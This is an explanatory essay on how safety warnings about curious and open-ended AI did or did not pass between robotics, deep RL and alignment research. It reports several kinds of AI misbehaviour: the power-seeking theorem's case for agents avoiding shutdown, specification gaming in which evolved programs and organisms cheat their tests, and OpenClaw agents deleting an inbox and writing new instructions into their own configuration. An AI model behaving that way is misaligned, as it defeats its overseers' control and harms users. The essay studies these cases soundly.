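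Alignment researchers meanwhile worried that AI systems might seek power without being asked to. Alexander Turner and colleagues formalized this worry mathematically in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021). They define an agent's power in a state as how well it could do from that state, averaged over many possible reward functions. They discuss empowerment as a related measure but object that it requires an arbitrary choice of how many steps to look ahead.

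An agent that must turn left or right illustrates the argument made by Turner and colleagues. Turning left leads to a single final state, in which the agent is switched off, and turning right leads to a choice of three others. If the rewards of the four states are independent random numbers between 0 and 1, the best state is on the right three times out of four. The agent can expect 0.75 from the right and 0.5 from the left, so it has more power if it turns right. They proved that in environments with this kind of symmetry, most reward functions make it optimal to keep options open, which often means avoiding shutdown.

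The theorem concerns optimal policies and treats all reward functions as equally likely. Designers don't choose rewards at random, and trained systems aren't optimal. Turner and Tadepalli extended the result in 2022 to some decision-makers that aren't optimal, but how well it describes trained systems is still an empirical question. An agent rewarded for its own empowerment is built to seek more options, so the theorem isn't needed to explain why it would. Empowerment, which roboticists had used to make machines explore, is therefore close to a measure that alignment researchers use to describe a danger.

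### Elon Musk's curious AI

In July 2023 Elon Musk presented his new company, xAI, in a live discussion on Twitter. He said the safest approach was to make an AI that is "maximally curious and truth-seeking", as Fortune (2023) reported. He argued that an AI trying to understand the universe would want to keep humanity, because humanity is more interesting than its absence, just as Earth is more interesting than Mars. He preferred this to programming morality into the AI, which raises the question of whose morality to use. He gave no formula for curiosity, so his critics had to guess what he meant.

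Scott Alexander replied in detail within days, in Astral Codex Ten's *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023). He liked the wish to avoid imposing one group's values, but he pointed out that scientists are curious about fruit flies and rarely treat them well. An AI might find suffering as interesting as happiness, and keep half of humanity miserable as a control group. It might learn all it wanted to know about flourishing people and move on to something else, or decide that studying us in simulation takes fewer resources. Musk's premise that people are interesting doesn't rule out any of these outcomes, because an AI could find people worth studying without looking after them.

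Alexander also objected that nobody knows how to give an AI this goal. Training rewards behaviour that looks curious, and many different goals produce the same behaviour. An AI that explores the Guatemalan jungle and the moons of Neptune might have the goal of knowing the position of every atom in the solar system. Once powerful enough, it could achieve that most easily by emptying the solar system. Alexander acknowledged that every AI company has this problem, but he thought curiosity made it worse because several similar goals would be terrible for people.

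He also argued that obedience is the safer starting point. If an AI follows orders, its owner can order it to be curious and later to stop. An AI whose overriding goal is curiosity would have no reason to stop. This argument applies however curiosity is defined, whether as compression progress or information gain. But it assumes that the people giving the orders are trustworthy, which is one of the assumptions Musk was trying to avoid.

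A reply titled *maximal curiousity is not useful* questions whether curiosity can be separated from values. A child may love dinosaur facts and hate his history homework, and most people care more about gossip than about the number of valence electrons in carbon. To build an AI that is curious in the ordinary sense, its designers would have to reconcile many people's preferences for some truths over others, turn them into a training objective, and make sure the AI adopted it. Musk hoped to avoid choosing a morality for AI, but deciding what counts as interesting is also a choice of values. Looks had met the same difficulty when he proposed weights for compression progress.

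Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, also from their book's supplement, that an AI can investigate things because the answers are likely to be useful, without valuing discovery for its own sake. If digging up a discoloured patch of ground takes 1 unit of effort and has a 2% chance of uncovering treasure worth 100, digging gains 2 on average, which exceeds the effort, so a calculating AI digs. They therefore reject the claim, which Musk's supporters might make, that any superintelligence will be curious because it has to learn about the world. They think such calculations are the most likely substitute for curiosity in a superintelligence, though they don't consider this certain.

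They add that even an AI that began with a drive to explore might replace it with the more efficient calculation. That seems right if curiosity is only a means to its other goals. But they also hold that an AI will usually refuse to change what it ultimately wants, so an AI whose goal was curiosity itself would usually keep it. That would include the AI Musk described, so the fruit-fly objection would still apply.

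Musk has since restated his position in a podcast with the Indian entrepreneur Nikhil Kamath. According to Particle.news' *Musk Says AI Must Pursue Truth, Beauty and Curiosity to Stay Safe*, he named truth and beauty alongside curiosity as goals for AI, warned that forcing an AI to believe falsehoods could make it "go insane", and said that a good future with AI is not guaranteed.

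## How does knowledge about safety pass between subfields?

Deep RL researchers kept the roboticists' warning about noise and made little use of their brief remarks about harm. This may be unusual to curiosity research, or AI researchers may often treat warnings from other subfields this way. The large studies of citation and collaboration measure how much AI researchers read and work outside their own field, but they don't count warnings separately.

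### How far AI researchers read

Much of the evidence concerns natural language processing (NLP), the study of how computers handle human language. *We are Who We Cite* (Wahle, Ruas and colleagues, 2023) examined about 77,000 NLP papers and the 3.1 million citations in them. The share of citations going to computer science rose from about 54% in 1990 to 83% in 2020. Over the whole period, linguistics received 7.6% and psychology, where the roboticists found their idea of curiosity, received 2.6%. NLP papers cite psychology less than the average field does.

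The same study uses an index of how widely a field spreads its citations:

diversity = 1 − Σ p²

where p is the share of citations that goes to each field. A field that sends 80% of its citations to one field and 20% to another scores 1 − (0.64 + 0.04) = 0.32. An even split between the two would score 0.5. From 1980 to 2020 the index for NLP fell by 0.18, while the average over 23 fields rose by 0.08.

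Part of this fall probably comes from the field's growth. In 1980, when there were few NLP papers to cite, only 5% of NLP citations went to other NLP papers. By 2020 the share was 40%, close to the average for all fields. Growth explains less of the field's dependence on computer science, which NLP cites more heavily than any other field in the study does.

AI researchers also cite fairly recent work. Wahle, Ruas and colleagues (2024), in *Citation Amnesia*, sampled papers from 20 fields and found that the average work cited in machine learning was 9.6 years old, compared with 10.7 in psychology and 14.9 in history. The share of citations to work more than ten years old has fallen from its peak by 5.5% in machine learning and by 12.8% in NLP. *Is there really a Citation Age Bias in NLP?* (2024), based on about 300,000 preprints in 15 fields, offers a less worrying explanation, that a fast-growing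 field has more new work to cite. When Wahle's group adjusted for growth, NLP still showed a fall of 10.4%, but they adjusted crudely, by dividing the average age by the logarithm of the number of papers.

This kind of forgetting can't explain much of what happened to curiosity. In 2016, Bellemare's group cited the 2007 paper on Intelligent Adaptive Curiosity, and nine years is about the normal age for a citation in machine learning.

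Muntakim, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Research Evolve?*, come closest to deep RL, because all their machine-learning papers are from NeurIPS. They traced 138,049 citations among papers on machine learning, NLP and computer vision, and compared them with what they would expect if references were chosen at random from the collection. In 2022–2024 the machine-learning papers cited one another 2.26 times as often as chance would predict, vision papers 0.65 times as often, and NLP papers 0.38 times as often. Any field with its own subject will cite itself more than chance predicts, but these three fields train similar neural networks, and it would be surprising if NeurIPS authors read more widely in robotics than in NLP.

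### Who works with whom

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, studied co-authorship between AI safety researchers, who mostly ask how to keep capable systems under control, and AI ethics researchers, who study problems such as bias and unaccountable decisions. Roytburg and Miller selected 6,442 papers on either subject from 102,329 papers at 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025, then mapped co-authorship among the 4,564 people who had written at least two of the selected papers.

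In the co-authorship network, 83.1% of links joined authors of the same kind. On average, a safety researcher can reach 16.9% of the ethics researchers within five co-author links. That figure would be 21.5% if the safety and ethics labels were shuffled at random, so the gap is real but not enormous.

Roytburg and Miller also argue that the connection between safety and ethics researchers depends on very few people. The best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58.0% of the shortest paths between the two groups, but the figure is still 52.9% when the safety and ethics labels are shuffled. Most of this concentration therefore comes from a few prolific authors who connect the whole network, rather than from a split between safety and ethics. In addition, 51% of the authors in the network are neither purely safety nor purely ethics researchers, according to the study's keyword-based classification.

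Roytburg and Miller acknowledge that co-authorship can't show whether researchers read each other's work. Their result still bears on the curiosity case because it suggests that publishing at many of the same conferences, as safety and ethics researchers do, doesn't make two groups work together.

### What makes an exchange worthwhile

Peter Galison, a historian of physics, introduced the idea of a "trading zone" in the 1990s. He noticed that theorists, experimenters and instrument builders in particle physics cooperated closely while disagreeing about what their shared objects meant. He compared them to peoples who trade using a simplified common language. They must agree on the terms of the exchange, but each group can value the goods for its own reasons.

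A reward formula is a good of this kind, because roboticists and deep RL researchers could both use it without sharing a purpose. This may also explain why the warning about noise spread more readily than the warning that a robot might be dangerous. The warning about noise was useful to anyone whose agent had stopped in front of a noisy screen, but researchers training agents on Atari had no robot to worry about.

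This explanation is a little too convenient, because we can call any idea useful after people have adopted it. Two other transfers into AI safety help test the explanation.

### A definition that crossed over

The first began with a question about animals. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, proposed the search for good reward functions that Barto later described in his chapter on intrinsic motivation. Their optimal reward problem is to find

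best reward = the r in R that maximises the average of F(life of an agent that learns from r)

R is the set of reward functions the designer can choose from, and F is the outside judge's score for the agent's life, averaged over the environments it might live in. Suppose F counts meals and the food is in closed boxes. An agent rewarded only for eating finds 40 meals in its life. An agent that also gets a small reward for opening boxes finds 70, because it learns sooner where food comes from. The second reward function therefore leads to a higher score on F, even though it rewards something F doesn't count.

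Singh and colleagues found that many reward functions can beat the obvious one, even in simple problems. The advantage comes from the agent's limits, since an agent with unlimited time to plan could maximise the fitness function F directly. *The Optimal Reward Problem* (Sorg, 2011), a doctoral thesis supervised by Singh and Lewis, develops the idea for agents that can't do this. Niekum, Barto and Spector (2010) used simulated evolution to search for good rewards, and published the work, *Genetic Programming for Reward Function Search*, in the developmental roboticists' journal, TAMD.

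Seven years later the problem turned up in alignment research. *Inverse Reward Design* (2017), by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, takes its definition of reward design from Singh's group and then runs it backwards. In the original problem the designer knows what counts as success and looks for a reward. In the inverse problem the agent has been handed a reward, called the proxy, and has to work out what the designer wanted. It assumes that designers tend to write proxies that work well where they test them:

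P(proxy | true reward) ∝ exp(β · true reward earned in training by an agent that follows the proxy)

where β expresses how reliable the designer is. The agent then uses Bayes' rule to get from the proxy to the probable true reward.

Suppose a designer trains a delivery robot in rooms without glass and rewards it for speed. The robot starts by assigning a probability of 0.5 to each of two possibilities, that breaking glass loses no points and that it loses 100. The speed reward would have worked equally well in the training rooms in either case, so the designer's leaving glass out of the reward is no evidence for either possibility, and both probabilities stay at 0.5. If the robot later meets a vase, a shortcut that gains 2 points but breaks the vase is worth 2 − 0.5 × 100 = −48 points on average, so the robot goes around it.

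If the training rooms had been full of vases, leaving vases out of the reward would have been stronger evidence that the designer didn't care about them. A designer who did care would probably have seen the robot smash some and written a different reward.

Safety researchers kept the mathematics of reward design but used it for a different purpose. Singh's group treated the gap between the reward and the designer's real standard as a tool, and curiosity was one way to use it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues treat the gap as a source of accidents, because designers are fallible. A follow-up, *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), still credits the reward design problem to the 2009 paper. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (March 2026) analyses an agent that optimises a proxy because the true reward is too complex to write down. By then, the distinction between the reward and the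 designer's standard was too common to trace to any one source.

### Stories that crossed over

The second transfer consisted of anecdotes. Researchers in digital evolution, who breed programs and simulated creatures by variation and selection, had long told each other about results that satisfied a goal as written but not as intended. Joel Lehman, Jeff Clune and dozens of colleagues collected these stories in 2018 in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*.

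Karl Sims wanted simulated creatures to evolve ways of moving fast, but some evolved to be tall and fall over. A system that repaired faulty programs was given one that sorted lists, and changed it to always return an empty list. The test accepted this because an empty list is never out of order. Charles Ofria tried to remove digital organisms that reproduced too fast by testing each one in isolation, but the organisms evolved to recognise the test and stop reproducing during it.

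Alignment researchers adopted the stories as standard examples of misspecified goals, and Victoria Krakovna of DeepMind included many of them in a public list of such cases. *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman, 2020) cites the collection and inverse reward design in the same sentence, as two reasons why AI systems may not do what their designers intended.

Unlike the roboticists' remark about danger, the stories described real events, were short enough to retell in two sentences, and illustrated a problem that alignment researchers had already named. Even so, nobody collected them in writing until 2018, more than twenty years after Sims's creatures. Researchers had mostly treated such results as bugs to fix, so the stories had spread by word of mouth.

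### Which explanation fits?

The 2007 paper on Intelligent Adaptive Curiosity warns, as part of the same argument, that noise will trap a curious robot and that such a robot may be dangerous. A deep RL researcher who found one warning had found the other, so the journal, the paper's age and its authors' fame can't explain why the field took up only the first.

| What could cross over | Form | Use to the readers | Result |
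|---|---|---|---|
| Warning about noise | Example, formula and remedy | Protects scores | Deep RL researchers cited it |
| Optimal reward problem | Mathematical definition | Models designers' mistakes | Alignment researchers adapted it |
| Digital evolution stories | Collection of real events | Illustrate misspecified goals | Alignment researchers adopted them |
| Warning about danger | Half a sentence | None in a simulator | No sign that it crossed |

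The first three items in the table and TAMER, the method for learning from human approval, passed between subfields, even though separate venues can delay the spread of ideas.

Benchmarks explain more of how knowledge about safety passes between subfields. Game scores fall when an agent gets stuck on noise, but they don't reflect harm, and neither did roboticists' usual measure of a robot's quality. Safety Gym supports this explanation, because researchers who trained agents on it had to report harm alongside reward. *Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026), a study of papers at the ICLR conference, suggests that papers often look alike because they aim at the same benchmark. If so, a benchmark that leaves out harm could lead many groups to neglect safety at the same time.

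Simulators matter mainly because they require less equipment and labour than physical tests. According to Ecoffet and colleagues, testing whether behaviour learned in simulation is safe in reality takes a physical robot, a simulation of it, a physical copy of the simulated surroundings, and someone to run the trials. Few groups will do that for a paper about exploration. But simulators can also measure harm. Safety Gym, for example, counts broken vases. And using a real robot doesn't guarantee that researchers will consider harm, which hardly came up in the play-mat experiment.

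Some relevant work is hard to find because subfields use different vocabulary. Ecoffet and colleagues point out that researchers in artificial life, who build lifelike digital systems, had studied how predictable such systems are without calling it safety. Someone searching for "safe exploration" wouldn't find the roboticists' remark about walls either. But deep RL researchers adopted the term "intrinsic motivation" along with its definition, so subfields can overcome differences in vocabulary.

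Researchers who work in more than one subfield help knowledge pass between them. Singh worked on exploration theory, the playroom agent and optimal rewards, and Lehman and Clune worked on digital evolution, Go-Explore and AI safety. But such overlap is not enough alone, since Achiam's thesis covers both curiosity and safe exploration without combining them.

### Safety papers on open-ended AI

The roboticists' warnings would most likely reappear in work on the safety of open-ended AI, which keeps producing new skills or inventions without a fixed list of tasks. Ecoffet and colleagues describe three levels at which such a system can go wrong: the ideal objective, which is what the designer hopes for; the explicit incentives, which are what the search process rewards; and the agent incentives, which are what the resulting agents learn to pursue.

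Ecoffet and colleagues use the example of biological evolution, treating it as though it had been meant to produce beneficial intelligence. Its explicit incentive was survival and reproduction, but the agents it produced want food, sex and company, and they use birth control. The researchers argue that much of what we value, including art and justice, exists because people escaped the incentive that shaped them. Alignment researchers usually try to make agents' goals match the explicit incentive, but in an open-ended search this might remove the creativity that makes the search worth running.

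The example's weakness is that people are judging their own escape. An AI that left its designers' incentives behind might arrive at values that people would hate. The paper acknowledges that much depends on this, and suggests that a good outcome is more likely if moral truths exist and capable agents can discover them by reasoning. Its case for a good outcome therefore relies heavily on a disputed philosophical position.

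Ecoffet and colleagues offer few firm recommendations but propose some experiments. One is to run an open-ended search for a while, copy it, and continue the copies with different random numbers. If the copies soon produce very different things, nobody can expect to predict what a single run will do. They also propose a benchmark in which a program must discover as many new behaviours as possible without ever trying one that crashes into a wall.

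The wall brings to mind Oudeyer's robot, but the paper cites no developmental robotics. The resemblance is probably a coincidence, since walls are the obvious hazard for a simulated robot in a maze. The proposed test is also stricter than anything the roboticists suggested, because it allows no collisions.

*Safety is Essential for Responsible Open-Ended Systems* (Sheth, Wehner and colleagues, 2025) starts from a definition by Edward Hughes and colleagues, in which a system is open-ended if its output is both novel and learnable. The output is novel if an observer who stopped learning today would always meet something later that is harder to predict, and learnable if an observer who has seen more of it predicts the rest better. The second condition builds the old lesson about noise into the definition. It rules out television noise, which Sheth and colleagues mention, because watching more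 of it never makes the rest easier to predict.

They conclude that nobody can fully check such a system in advance, because the novelty of what it produces will make its later products less predictable than the ones people tested it on. They recommend continuous oversight, limits on exploration, and alignment methods that keep adapting. They also claim that designers can have at most two of safety, speed and novelty.

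The argument has a gap, because something can be unpredictable without being harmful. A program that writes increasingly strange poems would meet the definition and hurt nobody. The successor paper, *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents*, which appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, partly concedes this. It says that novelty and learnability alone do not imply a failure of alignment, and it adds a separate measure of how well each product fits human values.

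The 2026 version adds incidents involving OpenClaw, software for running autonomous agents. One agent was supposed to ask before acting on a user's email, but it lost that instruction when the software condensed its memory, and it began deleting the inbox. Another scheduled a nightly job that added new instructions to its own configuration file, which people noticed only two weeks later. Sheth and colleagues present these agents as forerunners of open-ended AI. The incidents make the worry about changing systems more concrete, but they don't establish the three-way trade-off. The paper reports that OpenClaw gained over 300,000 users in 60 days, while an audit found 512 vulnerabilities in its collection of add-on skills. More careful engineering might have improved the security without making the agents less inventive.

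Both versions cite developmental roboticists, but neither cites them as sources on dangers. They mention two papers by Cartoni, Baldassarre and others as examples of robots that learn skills in an open-ended way, and they take an alternative definition of open-endedness from a 2023 paper by Sigaud, Baldassarre, Duro, Oudeyer and others. The 2026 version also lists a workshop on intrinsically motivated learning as a sign of growing interest. Their discussion of safety draws on the 2020 paper by Ecoffet and colleagues, and both thank Joel Lehman for discussing the work with them.

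### How much one case can prove

The curiosity case shows that separate conferences don't always keep knowledge apart, and that citing a paper doesn't mean taking up everything in it. It is much weaker evidence about which cause matters most when knowledge fails to pass between subfields. The warning about danger was useless for improving scores, and it was only half a sentence long with no experiment behind it. Either fact could explain why nobody repeated it.

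Separating the two would require a detailed warning about harm that doesn't help anyone's scores. Baldassarre and Duro's purpose framework comes close. It covers such harm in more detail and comes from researchers whom Sheth and colleagues already cite, but neither version of the Sheth paper mentions it. This suggests that detail alone isn't enough for a warning to pass between subfields, but the framework dates only from 2024, and one missing reference is weak evidence.

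The comparison cases are well known because they crossed over, so they are a biased sample too. Warnings that disappeared are harder to find, and reference lists don't record what people learned in conversation. A fairer test would be to collect all the warnings in a set of older papers, record how detailed and useful each one was, and only then look at what later researchers did with them.
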